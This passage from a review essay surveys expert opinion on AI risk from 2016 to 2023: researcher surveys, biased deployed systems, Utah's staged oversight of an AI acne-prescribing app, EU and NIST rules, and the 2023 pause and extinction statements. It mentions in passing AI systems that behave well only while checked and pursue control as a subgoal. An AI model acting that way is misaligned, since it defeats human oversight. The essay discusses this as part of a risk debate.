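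### Stanford's hundred-year study

Etzioni also sat on a 17-member panel that reported the same month. It was the first panel of a Stanford project, inspired by Eric Horvitz's Asilomar meeting, to review AI and its effects on society every five years for at least a century. The panel, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, considered how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030 and left out military uses.

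The most quoted verdict came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), whose panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel wrote that nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own, or was likely to in the near future. It expected self-driving cars, better diagnosis and help for elderly people, but also lost jobs and threats to privacy. It asked for more research on fairness, security and privacy, and warned that if society met AI mainly with fear, its missteps could hold back work on safety.

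Bostrom, Dafoe and Russell could have signed that sentence, because it denied only an "imminent" threat and they had never claimed one. The panel went further in its overview, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Its study covered city life over the next 15 years, which wasn't a good basis for that claim.

The panel was calm because of the state of AI in 2016. It saw no "general purpose" AI and thought that each application needed years of specialised research. This was a fair description at the time, but like the Asilomar panel's reliance on slow progress, it justified calm only as long as the trend continued.

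### The conference surveys of 2016 and 2019

By the time Etzioni was preparing his article, a team that included Dafoe had already asked researchers about dates and dangers separately. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues emailed all 1,634 authors they could reach from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. Between May and June 2016, 352 (21%) answered. The invitation didn't mention the topic, and respondents were paid. They averaged 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1 for a sample of people who hadn't answered. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so fewer than 352 answered any given one.

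HLMI now had its stricter meaning, in which machines beat human workers at every task and don't just match them in most professions. The question about outcomes was nearly the same as theirs: assume HLMI will exist, and divide 100% among five long-run impacts. "Human extinction" replaced "existential catastrophe" as the example of "extremely bad". The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. (These add up to 80%, because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

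The 5% figure became famous. In *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the AI Impacts researchers called it worthy of special note when scientists give their own project a one-in-twenty chance of something near extinction, but added that it might turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something". They had good reason to be careful, because answers about dates depended heavily on the wording. People asked for the year in which HLMI would be as likely as not typically said 40 years away, while those asked for its probability in 40 years typically said 30%.

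Another change in wording had a larger effect. Some respondents considered several specific jobs first and then the automation of all occupations. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any date. But the median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. The extinction question had only one wording, so nobody knows how much another would have changed the 5% result.

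Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous because its goals could differ from ours. 70% said the problem it described was at least moderately important, though only 5% put it among the most important in the field. The survey then asked a question that Etzioni had needed to ask, which was how valuable it is to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in the field. 63% said less valuable or much less valuable, and about 8% said more. Most of these researchers thought the problem was real but could wait, which supports the view that other work came first in 2016 but not the claim that experts saw no threat.

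Of the same researchers, 48% thought society should give safety research in general a higher priority, and 12% thought it should get a lower one. The two sets of answers are consistent if hardly anyone was working on safety, since a topic can deserve more researchers than it has and still matter less than the average topic.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated much of this in late 2019 and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, and 524 answered (20%). They also contacted the 2016 respondents again, and 84 replied. Among the 373 people from both groups who answered the question, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. For new respondents, HLMI meant that machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid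 to do them.

The fall from 5% to 2% is probably only weak evidence that researchers had become less worried. People favour round numbers, so the median can jump from one to the next when a few of them change their answers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which continued the 2016 series, found 5% again. Zhang and colleagues also scored the five outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad, and calculated an average expected value. It was 0.59 in 2019 and 0.52 in 2016, a difference that could easily be chance.

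They describe the 0.59, about midway between neutral and good, as a net positive outlook. That's correct on their scale, which treats extinction as only twice as bad as "on balance bad". Suppose a respondent gives 30% to extremely good, 40% to good, and 10% to each of the other three outcomes. Her score is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so she counts as more optimistic than the average researcher even though she gives a 10% chance to something like human extinction.

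By then there was also a little evidence on whether researchers could forecast their own field. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave even odds that AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033, and DeepMind achieved this in March 2020. A program beat top professionals at Texas hold 'em poker in July 2019, about two years earlier than respondents had predicted. Overall, though, they had expected AI to reach about four of the survey's milestones by the start of 2022, and it had reached only two. This small sample of results in games provides little evidence about anyone's ability to predict humanity's future.

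### Language researchers and the nuclear comparison

The last of these polls, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), did not ask for probabilities. It covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022, advertised it by email, on Twitter and with stickers at a conference in Dublin, and promised $10 to charity for each response. The results include only the 327 of 480 participants who had written at least two papers for the field's main association in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Americans made up 58% of the respondents, compared with 35% of the association's members.

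Respondents could "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree" with each statement, with no neutral option. They could also say that a question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough, but Michael and colleagues excluded those answers from the percentages. Of the remaining respondents, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that decisions by AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

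The 36% can't be compared with the 5% or the 2%. A nuclear war might leave most of humanity alive, so the bar is lower than extinction. "Plausible" is a weak word, and somebody who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably agree. On the other hand, the question didn't assume that HLMI would exist, and the deadline was the end of the century. Several respondents complained that nuclear war was too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed to something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI. They are right if "harm" means harm in general, but the figure may well overstate how many expected a catastrophe.

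Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups have already seen technology harm people like them, and so trust society less to manage something more dangerous. If so, attention to present harms made some researchers more worried about a future catastrophe, which counts against the view that one concern crowds out the other.

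Respondents also split on AGI, with 58% agreeing that understanding its potential development and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreeing that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. Michael and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined and told people to use whichever definition they thought best. Six years earlier, Stanford's panel had seen only specialised systems. Michael and colleagues link the renewed interest in AGI to models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which could handle many different language tasks.

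Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what their peers would say. Their guesses about AGI were about right. But they guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, and only 17% did. Researchers can evidently be badly wrong about what their own field believes, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who reports the consensus from memory.

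Some respondents rejected the catastrophe statement's premise that AI systems make decisions. They traced every such "decision" to the people who chose the training data, the design, the tests and the place of deployment. A researcher with this view might expect the catastrophe described and still disagree with the statement. She would also want rules for the people who make those choices.

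## 2016 to 2022: rules and practices for AI already in use

Researchers had started to work out such rules around 2016, after finding serious faults in software that courts and companies were already using.

### Two findings about biased systems

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and some American judges see its scores when they set bail or decide a sentence. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended within two years. Among defendants rated as higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the rating meant about the same for both groups. But among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

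Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis and argued that its scores were equally accurate for both races. ProPublica answered that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after allowing for criminal history, age, gender and whether they went on to reoffend. But both sides could be right on the main figures. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 100 people, one with 50 future reoffenders and the other with 20. In each group, it flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

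- In the group with 50 reoffenders, the tool flags 30 of them and 20 other people. Those 20 are 40% of the people who would have stayed out of trouble.
- In the group with 20 reoffenders, it flags 12 of them and 8 other people, who are 10% of those who would have stayed out of trouble.

Judging by arrests, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in Broward County reoffended. When the rates differ like this, a tool that makes mistakes can't treat both groups equally on all of these measures. Somebody has to decide which kind of error matters most, even if the software improves.

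In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They built their own test set from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, because the usual test sets contained mostly light-skinned faces. No system was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, according to MIT News. For women with the darkest skin, two of the systems had error rates of nearly 47%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

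Buolamwini and Gebru presented this work in 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (now FAccT). The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which AAAI runs with the Association for Computing Machinery, began the same year. People who studied harm from existing systems now had somewhere to publish alongside lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.

### What responsible deployment consists of

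Most responsible deployment practices are older than AI. Medicine and aviation adopted versions of them in response to their own accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's later argument for putting deployment first depends on these practices.

An organisation should first define what the system is for, whom it may be used on, and what it must never do, because the same system can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. In AAAI's 2025 report, Conitzer and Russell mention a system meant to avoid toxic molecules. When researchers flipped a sign in it, it produced highly toxic ones.

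Testing before release has to match the defined use, and an average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose darker-skinned women make up 5% of the test photographs, and a system gets 34.7% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 2.7%, which most buyers would accept. In the same report, Karen Myers warns that developers mostly test models on benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. These reveal little about how a system will perform in a particular workplace, among people who aren't AI experts.

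Documentation lets outsiders check what the developers did. A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and gives its intended uses, training data and test results for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the format in 2019. An impact assessment is usually written by an organisation before it uses a system, and sets out who could be harmed, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 proposal to extend the idea to research, by having peer reviewers require authors to discuss negative effects as well as benefits. All such documents depend on their writers being honest, which is one reason to want outside auditors too.

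In a staged release, the organisation starts with few users or close supervision, and adds users or loosens supervision only if the results are good enough. Human oversight means that a person can check the system's decisions, overrule them and switch the system off. That person needs enough time and authority to do so. Someone who approves 300 recommendations a day and almost never finds a mistake will probably stop reading them carefully.

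The owner of a system in use has to keep monitoring it, because the people it serves change and the system may too. Incident reporting means telling a regulator or the public about failures so that other organisations can avoid them. Redress means that people harmed by a system can get the decision corrected and receive compensation. This requires clear rules on liability. Conitzer and Russell ask how to assign responsibility when separate groups have built the parts of one system.

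### An AI that prescribes acne cream

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that uses nearly all of these practices. Normally only doctors and some other clinicians can prescribe drugs, but the state has waived that rule for a year for Nolla Health, a New York company. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the process. A patient scans her face with Nolla's app and fills in her medical history. The software scores her acne from clear to severe, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The conditions below come mainly from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and its contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

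| Practice | Conditions of the Nolla pilot |
|---|---|
| Defined use | Mild to moderate acne in adults; eight creams and gels, no pills; the software must block or refer patients who are pregnant, breastfeeding or severely affected |
| Testing | The company's own tests; independent clinicians review the proposal |
| Documentation | The state publishes the signed agreement |
| Staged release | Physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, review those for the next 400 weekly afterwards, then check at least 10% each month |
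| Human oversight | Patients can consult a physician free of charge at any hour |
| Monitoring | Monthly safety summaries, quarterly reports and outside auditors |
| Incident reporting | The company reports serious failures within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription |
| Redress and liability | A licensed physician's name is on every prescription; the company must insure itself and may not disclaim liability for medical harm |

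Before the software can send prescriptions on its own, two physicians must have agreed with it at least 95% of the time, and it must never have missed a "hard stop", a case it should have refused. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, a local broadcaster, that the company had already tested the software on more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

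The state learned some of this from an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard about the agreement late, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the legislature had created the programme to let the state temporarily waive rules and test AI in a controlled environment. The pilot continued, but the state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and changed the conditions for reducing supervision. Doctronic had needed 250 renewals in total, so it could have qualified on one kind of medicine and then renewed all the others with less supervision. It now needs 250 in each group of medicines. Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

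The Nolla pilot guards well against common mistakes. A fault that affects one patient in 50 is almost certain to turn up among the first 500, but one that affects one in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance. If the software later writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are dangerous, a physician who checks a random 10% each month has a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two. The state partly makes up for this by requiring a review of every reported adverse event, which works as long as patients notice the harm and connect it with the cream.

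Because the 95% requirement is an average, it can hide low agreement for a small group of patients. If one patient in ten has dark skin, and the physicians agree with the software on 70% of those patients and 98% of the rest, the overall figure is 95.2% and the software passes. The reviewers also see only what the app collects, so they can't account for a pregnancy that a patient doesn't mention.

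Some critics object to the principle. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the office about the earlier pilots, saying that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told reporters that an AI practising medicine alone should have to meet the same high standards as people, and that he doubted it could. Their objection is strongest on accountability, because by the final stage the physician whose name is on a prescription will usually not have read it. Patients can still sue, which gives the physician and the company good reason to be careful, but the threat of a lawsuit is a different safeguard from a doctor's judgment.

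The defence is that the drugs are mild. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the drugs are available over the counter. The office is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm, or harm that is harder to undo. This rule is sensible, but it also shows the limits of the method, because supervisors can relax their checks in stages only if early mistakes are small and good behaviour under supervision predicts good behaviour afterwards. An acne app can't detect whether a physician will read its prescription, but people who hold the extinction-risk view worry about systems that could, and that might behave well only while someone was checking.

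The pilot also covers only companies that applied to take part, so someone who asks a general chatbot about a rash gets none of these protections.

### Frameworks and laws

The United States and the European Union have both written general versions of these practices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. For a hospital, these would mean naming the people responsible, working out whom a system affects, testing it, and acting on the results. The framework is voluntary, so it has most influence where a customer, insurer or regulator requires it. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. AAAI's report also lists an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets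 out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Outside auditors can certify that companies meet it.

The EU's AI Act is binding. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few, such as predicting from someone's personality or profile alone that they will commit a crime. Fines for breaking these bans can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act classes other uses as "high-risk", including helping police assess whether someone will reoffend and sorting job applications. Companies that supply high-risk systems must test and document them, design them so that people can oversee them, monitor them in use and report serious incidents. Utah wrote largely the same practices into its contract.

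The Act takes effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Companies that make chatbots therefore came under the law before most of the uses that first alarmed people at FAccT.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. EU lawmakers included among these the problem of controlling a model that doesn't follow human intent. The same law therefore covers both biased hiring programs and models that escape control, although the researchers who study these problems have often had little contact with one another.

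### How ethics and safety came apart

People working on AI ethics and people working on AI safety were often hostile to one another. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that many AI researchers had reacted badly to the debate about superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Some people working on safety thought their problem was far more important than any other.

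Conitzer and Russell trace the split to the field's long-standing reluctance to speculate, which made AI researchers more comfortable with colleagues who studied harm that had already happened. People who extrapolated to machines more capable than humans got less support from academic AI and for a long time worked largely outside it.

The two chairs give several reasons for calling the division misleading. A self-driving car that runs over pedestrians is a safety problem today. Building an AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would plainly be unethical, however far off it is. A recommendation system that gradually leads people to believe conspiracy theories raises both kinds of concern. The two communities had also campaigned together against lethal autonomous weapons.

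These are good reasons to think that the problems of ethics and safety overlap, but weaker evidence that the two research communities did. In AAAI's own survey, 56% of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety thought that the two communities should coordinate more, which suggests that they saw them as separate. About three-quarters favoured joint conferences. The new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held one in February 2025 that drew 700 people.

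### Early attempts to join them

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) had already argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see near-term and long-term AI problems as disconnected, and that people working on each could benefit from the other side's work. Policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could significantly affect how the long-term ones turn out. For example, if governments now get into the habit of requiring reports of AI failures within 24 hours, they will be more likely to hear early about a much more dangerous system. People who work on present harm could also use the other side's forecasts and contingency planning.

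Baum (2018) proposed replacing the division between near-term and long-term AI factions in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He would instead separate people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from people who want it to benefit society, whether soon or in the long term.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, asked what the two labels meant, and found four different things mixed together:

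- capabilities: whether the problem comes from today's systems or from much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether the effects on society come soon or much later
- certainty: whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate about it
- extremity: whether to study harm of any size, or mainly the very largest

Each is a matter of degree. COMPAS is an existing system with well-documented errors, and its effects are far less extreme than extinction. But they could last a very long time if longer prison sentences make a family poorer and its children more likely to be arrested, so "near-term" fits the system's capabilities but is a poor description of its impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases, because one camp looks at current systems and the other at distant effects. Their own work mostly concerns medium- and long-term effects of AI that isn't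 very advanced.

They also think the labels make people misread one another. They give the example of Etzioni, who cited a poll about dates against Bostrom when the two disagreed over how important the problem was and whether anyone could make progress on it yet. They recommend that researchers state their assumptions. One person may work on fairness because she expects advanced AI to be a century away, and another because she believes the worst-off people alive today come first. Evidence of rapid progress should change the first person's priorities, but not necessarily the second's.

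Better labels are useful, but they can't remove every conflict. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge a tension between working on the most extreme problems and working on the best-understood ones, and grant money spent on one can't be spent on the other. The obvious way around this is to find work that serves both aims. Critch and Krueger list 29 research directions that might reduce existential risk. One is getting machines to reliably shut down or hand over to people, which Utah already requires of an app that treats acne. They also say that fairness and accountability could become matters of human survival if AI's effect on the world becomes much greater.

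*Bridging the gap* borrows an idea from law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy without having to agree on why. A FAccT researcher might support compulsory incident reports because they help people whom a system has wronged, while a safety researcher might support them because they could give early warning of a system that people can't control. Such an agreement is harder to reach on a halt to training more powerful models, because a halt would not help a defendant whom a court's existing software has misjudged.

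## 2023: rival public statements by researchers

In March 2023, four months after releasing the chatbot ChatGPT, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4. That month, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### The pause letter and the reply

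The institute wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, with governments imposing one if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared rules to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling existing products, and most AI research would continue. The institute also asked for regulators, outside audits, watermarks on AI-made media and liability for harm, much as people working on deployment had done.

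The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" gave its reasons as questions about whether we should let machines flood our media with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of our civilisation. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the letter.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), by 31 March over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed the institute's letter calling for a pause on AI development. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting a few experts, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that somebody had added false names, including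 Yann LeCun's and Xi Jinping's.

The institute cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of the risks. This 2021 paper, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, argued that language models string together plausible text without regard to its meaning. The four replied on the website of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023), accusing the institute that had cited them of "fearmongering and AI hype" over imaginary digital minds. They named three harms that were already happening: companies exploited workers and took people's data, synthetic media spread prejudice and polluted public information, and a few people gained ever more power. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. They wanted the law to make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs,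 and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people affected, such as artists whose work companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

They went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of these harms. Its first question is about propaganda, and they endorsed its request for watermarks. But they were right that its main demand, a pause on training the next models, does nothing for people harmed by the current ones.

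In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The institute suggested limiting the computation used to train a model, which would have been workable but wasn't in the letter. It also said that present harms and future risks were not mutually exclusive, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework.

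### Why people signed

For their course project *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers to ask what they had meant. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Only a few shared the institute's focus on existential danger, and many worried far more about misinformation, fraud, weapons, lost jobs or people's attachment to chatbots.

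Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but signed it because many technology leaders were saying for the first time that AI was too important to leave to the free market. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he had weighed it up and on average agreed with the sentiment. By contrast, the software researcher James Koppel thought that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

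Struckman and Kupiec's 37 interviewees can't represent thousands of signers. The two deliberately wrote to nearly every early signer at MIT, and their interviewees also included lawyers, philosophers and executives, so the proportions may be far off. But a few people like Vardi are enough to show that you can't infer a signer's beliefs from the text they signed.

The number of signatures is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 within two months, but the institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026, perhaps because the institute had removed names it couldn't verify.

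### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement. Its signers said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a law, a pause or money. The center wrote in the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to "open up discussion".

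The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most-cited computer scientists; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; and professors from Chinese universities. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so it avoided the institute's problem with false names. No leaders from Meta had signed.

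After May 2023 nobody could reasonably put such fears down to novelists and futurists, as Horvitz and Selman had in 2009.

The statement is much weaker evidence about the field as a whole. Undark reported that hundreds of the signers identified themselves as "AI Scientists". If there were 300 and the center had asked 500 AI scientists, 60% of them signed, which would be strong agreement. If 10,000 had seen the text, only 3% signed, though many of the rest may have agreed without signing. Without knowing how many were asked, nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

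Like the 2015 letter, the sentence also suited people with very different opinions. One signer might put the risk at 1% and worry mainly that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, while another might put it at 50% and want to close the laboratories. The head of a laboratory can sign next to both of them and go on training bigger models. The center's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the sentence did, since people can want the same priority for two risks without thinking them equally likely. (Campaigners in 2025 and 2026 asked for more specific things, including a ban on developing superintelligence.)

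Seth Lazar, a philosopher, Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Kapoor, replied the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. If the signers thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres. If they thought the danger was distant and depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance, then inequality, concentrated power and lost freedom should come first. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan expect a "rogue human" to do the same damage with AI's help long before any AI goes rogue. They also worry that the rules executives propose against rogue AI would entrench the executives' own power.

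The argument about executives is strong, because anyone who really expects his next product to kill everyone shouldn't build it. But as an argument about priorities, it overlooks dangers that need urgent work even though they aren't imminent. If engineers think a dam will fail at some point in the next 20 years, and a new one takes 15 years to build, they need to start soon. Several signers thought AI was like this, and Lazar and colleagues were guessing when they wrote that most signers thought the danger depended on an advance that nobody could anticipate.

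### The three pioneers

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. By the summer of 2023, Hinton and Bengio had signed the statement on extinction, while LeCun was calling the threat "preposterously ridiculous", a phrase Taylor (2023) quoted in the headline of *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

Hinton, who was 75, left Google at the start of May. "I have suddenly switched my views", he told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview that Fortune (2023) quotes. He had long believed computer models were less powerful than brains, and now thought they might be better. Brown reports his reasons in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. A language model has far fewer connections than a brain but knows perhaps a thousand times as much as any person. When one copy learns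 something, all the others can get it at once, whereas a physicist needs years to teach a student quantum mechanics. Hinton also expected somebody to let these systems choose their own subgoals, and thought they would soon find that gaining control helps with almost any goal.

He had no remedy. He said stopping might be rational, but it was naive to expect it while companies and countries were competing. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute replied on the university's website that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems.

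Bengio's change of mind is better documented, because he wrote about it himself. He had already helped to produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI and led an international working group on the subject. He had also read Russell's book on losing control of AI before it came out in 2019, and accepted its argument without doing much about it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that he used to think human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. GPT-4 then reasoned better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except its size and training. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years.

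He gave that range 90% confidence in one post and 95% in another, so neither figure deserves much weight. His other reason, which didn't depend on a date, was that he had read the safety research and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

In the second post, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks the question into four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation doesn't change:

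- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: given A, someone's instructions will make such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A, and B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D). Someone who answers 50%, 50%, 20% and 90% gets 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3%. If the same person raises their confidence in the defences to 99.9%, the result falls to 0.03%. The formula treats B and C as independent. Neither result is a probability of extinction, because "catastrophe" here includes the collapse of democracy. The formula is mainly useful for showing people where they disagree.

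LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mostly disputed C. He had argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the fear of a takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines" (quoted in Digital Trends). He also expected AI to become safe gradually, as aircraft did. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview with Time, he compared the fear to supposing that someone in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board.

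The point about instinct doesn't refute Hinton's argument about subgoals, which doesn't require a system to want power for its own sake. The comparison with jets is a better argument, but it assumes that failures will appear early and be small and visible. Rosman told Struckman and Kupiec that engineers normally "iterate", but that with AI there might be only "one shot at getting something right". His underlying disagreement with LeCun was about whether tests on weaker systems would reveal what stronger ones will do.

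Setting C to zero and keeping the other answers lowers the risk only from 3% to 2.5%, because someone may still give the machine a terrible goal on purpose. To dismiss the risk, LeCun would need a low A or a high D. He did see large barriers to AGI, which he discussed with Time in January 2024. He was still dismissing extinction fears in May 2026, after leaving Meta, when he called them "extremely destructive" and said that they were making some teenagers depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

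Bengio and LeCun agreed that the systems of 2023 posed no existential risk, but they took opposite sides in a debate before a paying audience in Toronto on 22 June. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against. According to Munk Debates (2023), 3% of the audience changed their minds. The motion specified no date or probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have voted either way.

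### Nature's editorial and the low bar

That same month *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and contrasted them with serious discussion of "actual risks". They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

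This suspicion applies more to the chief executives who signed than to Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. A claim can also be true even if a company profits from it.

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly answered the editors in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). Connelly directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Price had helped to run. They found it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Price (2024) developed their other objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, where he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we may ignore it.

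Price uses examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show that the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with chest pain because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than running unnecessary tests. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price infers that setting aside the risk of extinction carries a far heavier burden of proof than taking it seriously. He thinks *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to meet that burden.

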